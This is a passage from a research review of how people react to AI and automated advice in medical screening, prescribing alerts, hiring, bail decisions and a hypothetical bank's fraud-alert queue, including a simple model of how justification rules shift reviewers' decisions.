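The largest example comes from routine practice in the German breast screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and they could choose to use software that hid its strongest warnings until they had finished reading. If a radiologist called an examination unsuspicious but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

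Among the 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the software, this alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had cancer. The radiologists had missed these cancers on first reading and changed their minds after the alert, although the second reader might have caught some of them anyway. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with the software and 5.7 in the group without it. The recall rate was slightly lower in the group with the software.

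These figures support showing an alert after a first reading, but they don't establish that this is better than showing it beforehand. Eisemann and her co-authors compared the software with no software, and nobody in the study saw the strongest warnings before making a first reading. The company that makes the software employed some of the researchers.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion after either an AI or another person had given the first. The odds that the radiologist corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI flagged too many healthy women.

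The reviewer's first answer should include the action she would take as well as her assessment of the case. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists put breast images into diagnostic categories and recommended what to do next. Even when they chose the right category, they changed their recommendation to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. Similarly, an analyst who records only that a payment "looks regular" could still block it after seeing the alert.

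### Clinging to the first answer

The opposite worry is that people who have committed to an answer will ignore a better aid. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 pictures, each shown for three quarters of a second. An aid gave its answer only after they had given theirs. The students then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or for the aid's on ten random pictures. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. In a similar experiment, 67% did so although the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

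In an experiment where the aid's verdict came first, participants were instead more likely to err by following the aid than by ignoring it. They were wrong on 27% of the pictures that the aid got wrong and on 13% of those it got right.

The 81% figure is weaker evidence against judgement before the alert than it seems. The students made a single choice about whose answers would count for a reward, whereas an analyst could revise each answer after seeing the aid's verdict. People who get that chance often take it. The German radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts that contradicted them, and participants in the face-matching experiment changed 44% of the answers that the AI disputed.

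It can be reasonable to keep an answer when the AI disagrees. The face-matching AI was right on 92.5% of all pairs, but on only about 64% of those where it disagreed with the participant. People and the AI mostly agree on easy cases, so the AI is wrong more often when they disagree. Participants were right 93.2% of the time by choosing when to give way, compared with the 92.5% they would have reached by always giving way.

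Some of them did stick to their own answers too often, keeping 41% of their wrong answers after the AI had correctly contradicted them. They were also less confident when they correctly switched to the AI's answer than when they correctly kept their own. An analyst who expects an audit has another reason not to switch, because people who must justify a position they have already taken tend to defend it.

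### Time and acceptance

In the student-support experiment, people who answered first took 16.4 minutes on average, about 19% longer than the 13.8 minutes the others took. For a bank, that would be a lot of extra time if the extra answer did not reduce errors.

The evidence that people dislike the procedure is weaker than often assumed. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not like them significantly less overall. The dislike came from participants who enjoy demanding thinking, who also gained the most on the full task of removing an ingredient and finding the best replacement. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, participants who enjoy demanding thinking and those who don't gained about equally when the AI was wrong.

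Participants had to tolerate the designs for only about 15 minutes. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested such methods in single sessions. After a month, an analyst might be pasting the same stock reason into every case.

Requiring a first answer only some of the time can limit the burden on reviewers. Conffab's *Over-reliance and deskilling*, a summary of a design talk, describes bridge and tunnel inspection software that periodically asks engineers to classify defects before it shows them the AI's findings. From the comparison, engineers learn where the AI does better and also find defects that it missed. The summary gives no error rates.

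### Keeping reviewers blind in an alert queue

In a queue that contains only alerts, the analyst knows that the aid flagged the payment even when the score and reasons are hidden, and the flag is the most important part of the aid's output.

The bank could restore some uncertainty by mixing unflagged payments into the queue. If it adds 585 at random, one for each alert, and tells the analysts, they can no longer assume that the aid flagged the payment in front of them. The share of frauds in the queue would fall from about 15% to just under 8%.

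With the earlier figures of $5 per check and $1,000 per fraud, the bank loses nearly $4 on each unflagged payment it checks, so the extra payments would cost it about $2,300. If wrongly blocking a customer costs the bank $50, the mixed queue would have to prevent 46 wrongful blocks among the 495 false alerts to cover that cost. Adding one unflagged payment for every four alerts would cut the cost to a quarter, but an analyst who assumed every payment was flagged would be right four times out of five.

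Random payments may also be easy to recognise. If most of them are small purchases at familiar shops, an analyst will soon learn that a large transfer to a new account was probably flagged by the aid. The bank could instead choose unflagged payments that almost triggered an alert, which would be harder to tell apart from flagged ones and more likely to include a missed fraud. It would still need a random sample to estimate how many frauds the aid misses overall.

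Even when all cases share one list, reviewers can easily learn part of the software's result before judging a case, as the German screening software shows. It hid its strongest warnings but visibly tagged 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal before anyone had read them. A radiologist who saw no tag therefore knew that the software had not ruled out a problem, although only about 4% of the untagged examinations carried a hidden warning. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with the tag and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning. The tagged images may have been easier to read, but if the tag led radiologists to look less carefully, it would make omission errors more likely.

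## Responsibility notices, kept records and rewards in tests with AI advice

Because hiding the alert is awkward in a queue and audits take up an expert's time, organisations often try easier measures, such as reminding reviewers that the decision is theirs, keeping a record of what the AI recommended, or paying a bonus for accuracy. They may also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing with it, perhaps without meaning to influence anyone. None of these measures has strong evidence to support it. The clearest improvement came from an experiment that combined pay with instant feedback, but that result is hard to interpret.

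### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants might therefore remind its recruiters that they are responsible for the choice. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a notice makes people check the AI's ratings.

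Their 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

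One group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third group instead read a notice about the law, saying that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. The notice therefore included a mild form of pre-decision accountability.

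| | Basic information | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Interview transcripts opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The error warning increased some kinds of checking, but only four of the 18 measures differed significantly from those of the group with basic information. The responsibility notice had no significant effect on any of them. Neither notice led to better choices, although there was little room for improvement because every group already picked more than four of the five suitable applicants. People who read the error warning still rated their own decisions higher than the group with basic information did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale).

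The experiment also varied whether the dashboard gave each applicant one overall score or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. This made no difference to how much people checked the applicants' own pages or whom they chose.

The responsibility notice may have an effect despite the null result. For the first job, people who had read the notice opened about two more detailed pages than those with basic information, with a 95% confidence interval from four fewer to eight more. That range includes no effect, but it also includes the increase of about seven pages that the error warning produced. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

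Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility for a decision's outcome may help less than responsibility for the process. This explanation fits their experiment poorly, because in their own notice they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that participants in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so a notice adds little. The airline pilots may also have expected evaluation, whereas the comparison group in the 2000 flight-simulator experiment believed that nobody was recording their performance.

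The notice does seem to have made people feel more responsible. Those who read it averaged 3.50 out of 5, against 2.64 in the group with basic information. But the question was whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law, which only the notice group had read about. Their score may be higher partly because they remembered the notice.

A banner at the invented bank saying "You are responsible for this decision" would have the same weakness as the "Verify" prompt in the flight simulator, because it would appear with both good and bad alerts.

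### Explanations and felt responsibility

The AI's explanations may also affect how responsible people feel. For *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received AI advice, and about half also saw which features of the car had influenced the advice. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI made clear mistakes. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the decisions.

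Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. After controlling for trust and felt responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer correct answers to follow wrong advice. But they also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with giving up more correct answers. An explanation might therefore help an analyst spot a bad alert while also making her feel that the aid is responsible for the decision.

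Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, so their study is weak evidence that felt responsibility caused any errors. Following the AI may have affected how responsible people felt, rather than the other way round. The same doubt applies to the students in Skitka's flight simulator who felt they could off-load responsibility.

### Keeping the AI's output on file

When a record is kept, someone may later ask why a reviewer disagreed with the AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested how this affects radiologists reading chest X-rays. Six radiologists read the same 90 images in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

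The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the next two, they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image, supposedly from an AI program, and the experimenter read it aloud. In one of these sessions they believed the hospital would keep the AI's results in the patient's file, and in the other that it would delete them. In the last session, they again believed the hospital would keep the results, and a box marked any area the AI flagged as suspicious. The researchers had chosen the results themselves and used the same ones each time, with eight false alarms and four missed cancers.

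| | No AI | Results kept | Results deleted | Results kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up after a false alarm | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| No follow-up for a cancer the AI called normal | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |

Most of the harm came from the wrong results themselves. False alarms increased unnecessary follow-ups by about 35 percentage points when the radiologists expected the hospital to keep the results, and by 29 when they expected it to delete them. This 5.5-point difference was statistically significant, but the 6.3-point difference for missed cancers was not.

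These differences come from very few readings. Bernstein and his co-authors excluded one radiologist who suspected the true purpose of the study and had not noticed whether the hospital would keep or delete the results. The other five each read eight false alarms per session, 40 in total, so 5.5 points is about two readings. For the four missed cancers, 6.3 points is about one reading in 20. The box was associated with the same 5.5-point fall in unnecessary follow-ups, which was not significant.

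Five readers were enough to show that wrong AI results mislead practising radiologists, because the effect was large. The session without AI always came first, but practice cannot explain the effect, because the same radiologists became more accurate where the AI was right. Five readers are too few, however, to establish that keeping the AI results makes the problem worse, or to estimate how much worse it would make it in another hospital.

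The possible effect of keeping the AI's finding on file still matters, because it goes against the hope that more accountability leads to more careful checking. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its finding is on file, and a radiologist may well expect a jury to be hard on a doctor who disregarded it. Nobody in the experiment risked a lawsuit, so this motive could be stronger in a hospital. All the radiologists believed that the researchers would compare their performance with their colleagues', but they still followed many of the AI's wrong results.

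A kept record would put an analyst at the bank in a similar position. If she approves a fraudulent payment despite an alert, the file will show that she ignored a warning, but if she blocks a legitimate one, it will show only that she followed the system.

People may also turn to an algorithm because it looks impartial. In the working paper *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Participants then saw an estimate from either an algorithm or an estate agent and could revise their own. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a loan application.

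When participants did not know how accurate the adviser was, those filling in the loan application relied more on the algorithm than those deciding whether to sell did. In another experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the estate agent more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate did. Aghazadeh and colleagues treat the loan application as putting more pressure on people to justify themselves. But they did not require participants to justify anything, and loan applicants also have a financial interest in the figure. Moving towards an algorithm's estimate also counts as automation bias only if that estimate is worse than the person's own.

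### Pay and instant feedback

Paying for accuracy might make reviewers more careful, even though it is not a form of accountability. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether bonuses combined with feedback could reduce "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave 450 online participants reasoning puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. On all but one puzzle, participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

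Just over half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice, if they opened the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed correct advice, if they opened the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
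| Correct without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The first row shows that people rejected wrong advice more than twice as often when they had bonuses and feedback, without becoming more suspicious of correct advice. Even then, they accepted wrong advice more often than they rejected it.

The improvement is harder to interpret because people with bonuses and feedback also did much better when they had no chatbot (third row). Accuracy was lower when a wrong chatbot was available than when there was no chatbot, by about 12 percentage points without bonuses or feedback and about 19 points with them. The difference between 12 and 19 could be due to chance, especially as each person solved only one puzzle without a chatbot. But there is no sign in these figures that bonuses and feedback reduced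 the harm done by wrong advice.

A likely explanation is that participants got better at the puzzles. Someone who has worked out the answer can see that the chatbot is wrong, even if she is no more wary of AI than before. Among participants who used the chatbot once or not at all, accuracy rose from about 45% to 65%, much as it did on the puzzle without a chatbot. Higher accuracy is valuable, but it is different from learning to resist an aid.

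The effects of the bonuses and the feedback also cannot be separated, because every participant had both or neither. The money could have made people think harder from the first puzzle. Feedback could have taught them that the obvious answer was often wrong, or that the chatbot could not be trusted. Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups, one with only bonuses and one with only feedback. The higher accuracy without a chatbot does not show which was responsible, since either could have caused it.

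In a much larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) offered a bonus without feedback. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Half learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would earn an extra £0.75 on top of the £1.95 everyone received. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many wrong figures people accepted.

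This might suggest that feedback mattered more than money in the puzzle experiment, but the two bonuses were very different. A participant who doubted that she could finish in the top 10% had little reason to try harder, whereas Shaw and Nave paid for every correct answer. Some errors were also hard for laypeople to recognise, and more effort would not help much if they did not understand the rules for what to count as a company's emissions. Participants caught only 31% of the figures that broke those rules, compared with 82% of those with spelling slips such as confused digits.

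Another result from the emissions experiment fits the idea that feedback matters. Half of the participants saw three correct figures first and the other half saw three wrong ones, but this did not affect how they treated the next seven. In the Berlin life-support experiments, by contrast, students who had seen the aid fail later accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses. Participants checking emissions figures received no feedback, so they could learn from an early error only if they noticed it.

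The bank would find it difficult to give analysts instant feedback. A customer whose rent payment is blocked will probably complain within days, but a fraud that an analyst approves may take much longer to discover. Analysts would then hear about their wrongful blocks sooner than about the frauds they let through, which could make them too willing to approve payments.

### Making disagreement more work

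Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in. Agreeing took a single click in both groups.

People who had to supply the right figure challenged the AI less often. They accepted more of its wrong figures, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but also rejected fewer of its correct ones. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, a statistically significant difference, but a regression that allows for other factors found no change.

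Four of the seven scored figures were wrong and three were correct. For overall accuracy to hold steady, the rejection rate for correct figures must therefore have fallen by more percentage points than the acceptance rate for wrong figures rose. Perhaps some people looked for a better figure, found none and realised that the AI had been right. Others may have clicked "correct" to save time. We cannot tell from the two groups' accuracy how common each response was.

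The effect on a workplace depends on which mistakes matter more and on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose an analyst at the bank can block a payment with one click but must fill in a form to approve one that the aid has flagged. If she reacts as these participants did, she will approve fewer flagged payments. This would catch a few more of the 90 frauds in her queue but also block payments from more of the 495 honest customers.

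### Do online studies exaggerate the problem?

Much of the evidence on AI advice comes from people who do short tasks online for a small fee. They face no consequences if they misjudge a car's price or a company's emissions, so they may accept an AI's answer that they would have checked at work. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by such workers and warn that pay can become their main motive, whatever stakes they are asked to imagine. Roughly four in ten of the studies mentioned only a fixed payment, which workers can earn fastest by agreeing with the AI.

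*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, supports this concern. It discusses ten studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the ten gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others gave experts tasks like those in their own jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four that found no bias also gave experts suitable tasks.

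According to the survey, a lack of incentive may explain much of the bias in earlier studies. Knowledge and task difficulty may also contribute, since experts know more than online workers and most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check. Fourteen studies are too few to separate the effects of stakes, knowledge and difficulty. Studies of experts also tend to be small, which makes it easier to miss a real effect.

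*What is Human in Judgment?* asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and 702 young members of the public to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from an AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the study estimates that about 8% of cadets' trials and 18% of the public's ended in such a switch.

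Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44% and 45% of trials), so the cadets were not simply more suspicious of AI. The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. For the public, the two figures were almost the same.

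Higher stakes are unlikely to explain the cadets' advantage, because the cadets received only a tiny amount of course credit for completing the survey, whether or not they answered correctly. However, they were much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to reject advice. The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI.

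Participants' attitudes to AI can also affect how biased a sample appears. In the emissions experiment, people who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate. About half of the participants had not taken the earlier survey of attitudes, and they performed much like the people who viewed AI most favourably. Estimates of automation bias from online workers may therefore depend partly on which workers signed up.

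Wrong AI results strongly affected the radiologists who read chest X-rays, even though the task resembled their daily work. They too knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the puzzle experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild" and that the next step was to study higher-stakes settings such as medicine and law.

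Those settings will not necessarily show less automation bias. A fraud analyst who could lose her job over a missed fraud has more reason to check an alert than someone earning 20 cents a puzzle. She also has more reason to follow an alert she doubts, because she may have to defend her decision later. Online studies probably exaggerate errors caused by not bothering to check, but they may understate errors caused by people protecting themselves.

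## Rules that make reviewers justify disagreement or agreement

Hospitals and courts often require a reason when someone rejects an automated recommendation but not when someone accepts it. European data protection law tends in the opposite direction, giving little weight to review by a person who merely agrees with the software. Having to justify disagreement makes people follow the software more often, whether it is right or wrong. This helps only where the software's advice is better than what people would otherwise have decided.

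### A simple model

Suppose a reviewer has looked at an alert and thinks it has a probability *p* of being right. Accepting a wrong alert would cost her *A*, dismissing a right one would cost her *D*, and justifying a dismissal costs her *J* in time and trouble. Her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A* if she accepts and *p* × *D* + *J* if she dismisses. Dismissing is therefore cheaper when

*p* < (*A* − *J*) / (*A* + *D*)

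Suppose that accepting a wrong alert and dismissing a correct one each count as a loss of 10 for the reviewer. If nobody asks for reasons, her threshold is 10/20, or 0.5, so she dismisses any alert that she thinks is probably wrong. If she has to fill in a form to dismiss an alert, and that burden counts as a loss of 4, the threshold falls to 6/20, or 0.3. She will then accept an alert that she thinks has only a 40% chance of being right. If she also has to fill in the same form to accept an alert, the two burdens cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.5.

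| Which decision needs a reason | She dismisses the alert if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Dismissing it | 0.3 |
| Accepting it | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.5 |

At the invented bank, wrongly blocking a customer costs $50 and missing a fraud costs $1,000. An analyst who treated these costs as her own would block a payment if its chance of fraud exceeded 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. She would block the average flagged payment, which has a 15% chance of fraud, but approve the monthly rent payment, which has a chance of just under 2%.

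If the analyst had to fill in a form to approve a flagged payment, the form would make her block the rent payment only if it cost her more than about $31. A form that takes as long as a $5 check should hardly matter. But the analyst has to fill in the form herself, and she doesn't pay the $50 or the $1,000. If the customer's trouble barely affects her, even a short form could be enough to make her block his payment.

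The model takes *p* as given, but writing a justification may make the reviewer look again and improve her estimate. If the rule covers only dismissals, she gets this benefit only on alerts she is inclined to dismiss. Commission errors happen on alerts she is inclined to accept, where the rule doesn't require a justification.

The one-sided rule may also discourage her from checking. If she starts at 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, one contrary fact in the payment history could change her decision. With the threshold at 0.3, the same fact might not change it, so she has less reason to look for it. Requiring a justification for either decision avoids this, but the bank then needs 585 justifications instead of only those for dismissals.

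### Antibiotics

The best evidence for a one-sided burden comes from a trial on antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe for colds and other infections that antibiotics do not help. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to different combinations of three measures, or to none, for 18 months.

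Under one measure, the software prompted clinicians to justify in writing any antibiotic they ordered for such an infection. The justification went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box blank, the record showed that no justification was given. Clinicians could avoid any note by cancelling the order. The other measures were a list of alternative treatments and a regular email comparing each clinician with the best performers.

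The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics when they should not have:

| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |

Inappropriate prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the practices that required written justification and by 11 points in the practices with no measure. All the clinicians had taken a course on the prescribing guidelines, and they may have been more careful because they were in a study. The seven-point difference is still large relative to a rate of 13%. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that a smaller pilot found no significant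 effect, but the pilot's estimate was too imprecise to contradict the main trial.

Having to justify antibiotic prescriptions helped because the advice against antibiotics is nearly always right for these infections, so making doctors follow it more often does little harm. Doctors also had an incentive to overprescribe, since refusing a prescription can mean an annoyed patient or, rarely, a missed bacterial infection, while the harm from resistant bacteria falls mostly on other people.

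In the model, such a doctor might have an *A* of 10 and a *D* of only 1. She would then reject the advice unless she was at least 91% sure it was right. If she had to justify rejecting it, and doing so added a burden of 4 on the same scale, this threshold would fall to 55%. The one-sided burden moves her closer to the decision she would make if she bore all the consequences herself.

The improvement did not last after the software stopped requiring justifications. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose over the next 12 months relative to the control practices. In the practices that had required justification, it rose from about 6% to 10%. In the control practices, it fell from 14% to 12%, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions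 could continue to work*.

This suggests that the requirement worked mainly by adding effort or by reminding doctors. If writing reasons had taught them to judge infections better, they should have kept more of the improvement. Comparing doctors with their peers had a longer-lasting effect, perhaps because it did not depend on prompts in the medical record, as the researchers told USC.

### Reasons for overriding hospital alerts

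Hospitals use a similar requirement much more widely for drug alerts. CDSiC (2025), a US project on clinical decision support, explains that clinicians who decline a recommendation often have to give an "override reason". There is little evidence that this changes what they prescribe.

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies of how often prescribers followed computerised drug advice. Requiring a reason did not appear to increase acceptance. Of the alternatives, only matching alerts to people's roles appeared to increase it, for example by sending some to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor. Prescribers accepted about 39% of alerts that interrupted them with a pop-up window and 62% of those with other designs.

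These comparisons are rough because they involve different hospitals and different alerts. Higher acceptance is also an improvement only if the alerts are right. But if choosing a reason from a menu takes two seconds, *J* is close to zero, and the model would predict this result.

The reasons reviewers give are often unreliable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined warnings about dangerous drug combinations in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Of the three levels of warning, the most serious made the prescriber stop one of the drugs before continuing, and the mildest did not interrupt the prescriber. Prescribers could override the middle level by choosing a reason such as "Will monitor as recommended" or "No reasonable alternatives".

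Prescribers overrode about 60% of these middle-level warnings. Slight and colleagues checked patient records for eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. They considered 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 cases (36%).

More experienced prescribers were not more likely to do what they had said they would. Based on the study's percentages, staff physicians carried out the intended action in about 67 of 143 appropriate overrides (47%), compared with about 147 of 195 (75%) for other prescribers. The sample contains only heavy overriders, so typical prescribers may be more reliable. The study also had no group that could override without giving a reason, so it cannot show whether asking for one helped.

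Prescribers who override an alert without giving a reason may still have one. In 80 cases, the prescriber chose "Other" and left the text box empty. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of these cases, most often that the patient had taken the two drugs together before. These prescribers apparently knew why they were overriding the alert but did not think the reason worth typing.

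The reasons prescribers recorded for overriding alerts in two Saudi hospitals were close to useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that prescribers chose no reason for 38% of overridden alerts and "physician approved override" for another 43%, which only restates that somebody overrode the alert. They typed a reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". If the invented bank gave its analysts a menu with "reviewed, appears legitimate" at the top, its records would probably be similarly uninformative.

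A much heavier burden does change decisions. In a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia, one group received an ordinary warning about combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. For the other group, the software nearly blocked the order, and clinicians usually had to phone the pharmacy to go ahead. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57% of the near-blocks, compared with 14% of the ordinary warnings.

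The researchers stopped the trial early because the near-block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, but lists this trial as an exception in which an alert did harm. In the model, a burden as large as *A* lowers the threshold to zero, so the reviewer accepts even an alert she is certain is wrong.

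People also find ways around burdensome requirements. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes a review of such blocks in which some clinicians avoided the form containing them and others apparently entered false data to stop the block from appearing. An organisation that used those records to improve its alerts would be relying on false data.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Kentucky's courts show that requiring reasons may achieve little when the decision-maker has stronger concerns. The state made judges consult a risk score before deciding whether a defendant should stay in jail until trial. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, the law called for releasing defendants without cash bail if their scores were low or moderate, but judges could override this recommendation if they gave a reason.

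According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge overrode the recommendation in about two thirds of cases involving low or moderate scores. The share of these defendants who went free rose by four percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points, from 63% to 100%, if judges had always followed the recommendation.

The Intercept (2020) gives a larger figure, a 13-point increase in releases without bail in the months after the score became mandatory. The two figures measure different things, and releases without bail can rise faster than releases overall because some of these defendants would previously have paid bail and gone home.

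The requirement to give a reason began at the same time as the mandatory score and the new default, so its separate effect is unknown. It clearly did not make overrides rare. Hardly anyone hears about a defendant who stayed in jail unnecessarily, but a judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Writing a sentence of explanation is a small burden compared with that risk.

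*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks judges feared mistakes less when they could point to the recommendation. In the model, this lowers *A*, the penalty for accepting wrong advice. If *A* falls from 10 to 6 and *D* stays at 10, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, which is similar to the effect of requiring judges to justify disagreement.

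Whether rules should discourage overrides depends on whether the overrides improve decisions. A study of 62 bail judges found that about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the better judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The successful group included only about six judges, so the evidence about their methods is uncertain.

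Overrides can also introduce prejudice. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites work by Albright in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. This is a good argument for asking judges to explain their overrides. The argument does not apply everywhere, since some research on child welfare suggests that caseworkers' overrides reduced racial disparities.

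Judges differ so much in how often they follow recommendations that the same justification rule will affect them very differently. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendation often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. Both are already in the file, so a judge can always cite them as a reason for departing.

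The model gives every dismissal the same *J*, which understates the value of written reasons. A judge with specific information that the tool lacks can write it down quickly, while one with only a hunch will find it harder to explain. Requiring specific evidence might therefore discourage bad overrides more than good ones. A menu of stock reasons lacks this advantage because every reason takes one click.

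Some legal scholars would instead base the requirement to give reasons on the outcome. They propose written reasons for every bail ruling except unconditional release, whether or not the ruling agrees with a score. At the bank, analysts would then have to justify every block, including those the aid recommends. Such a rule protects people from mistaken interventions, but it makes missed frauds more likely.

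### Supervisor approval in child welfare

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected many wrong risk scores even though they needed a supervisor's permission to do so, which is a bigger obstacle than having to write a sentence. The workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. A tool gives them a risk score based on administrative records. After the county introduced it, staff discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

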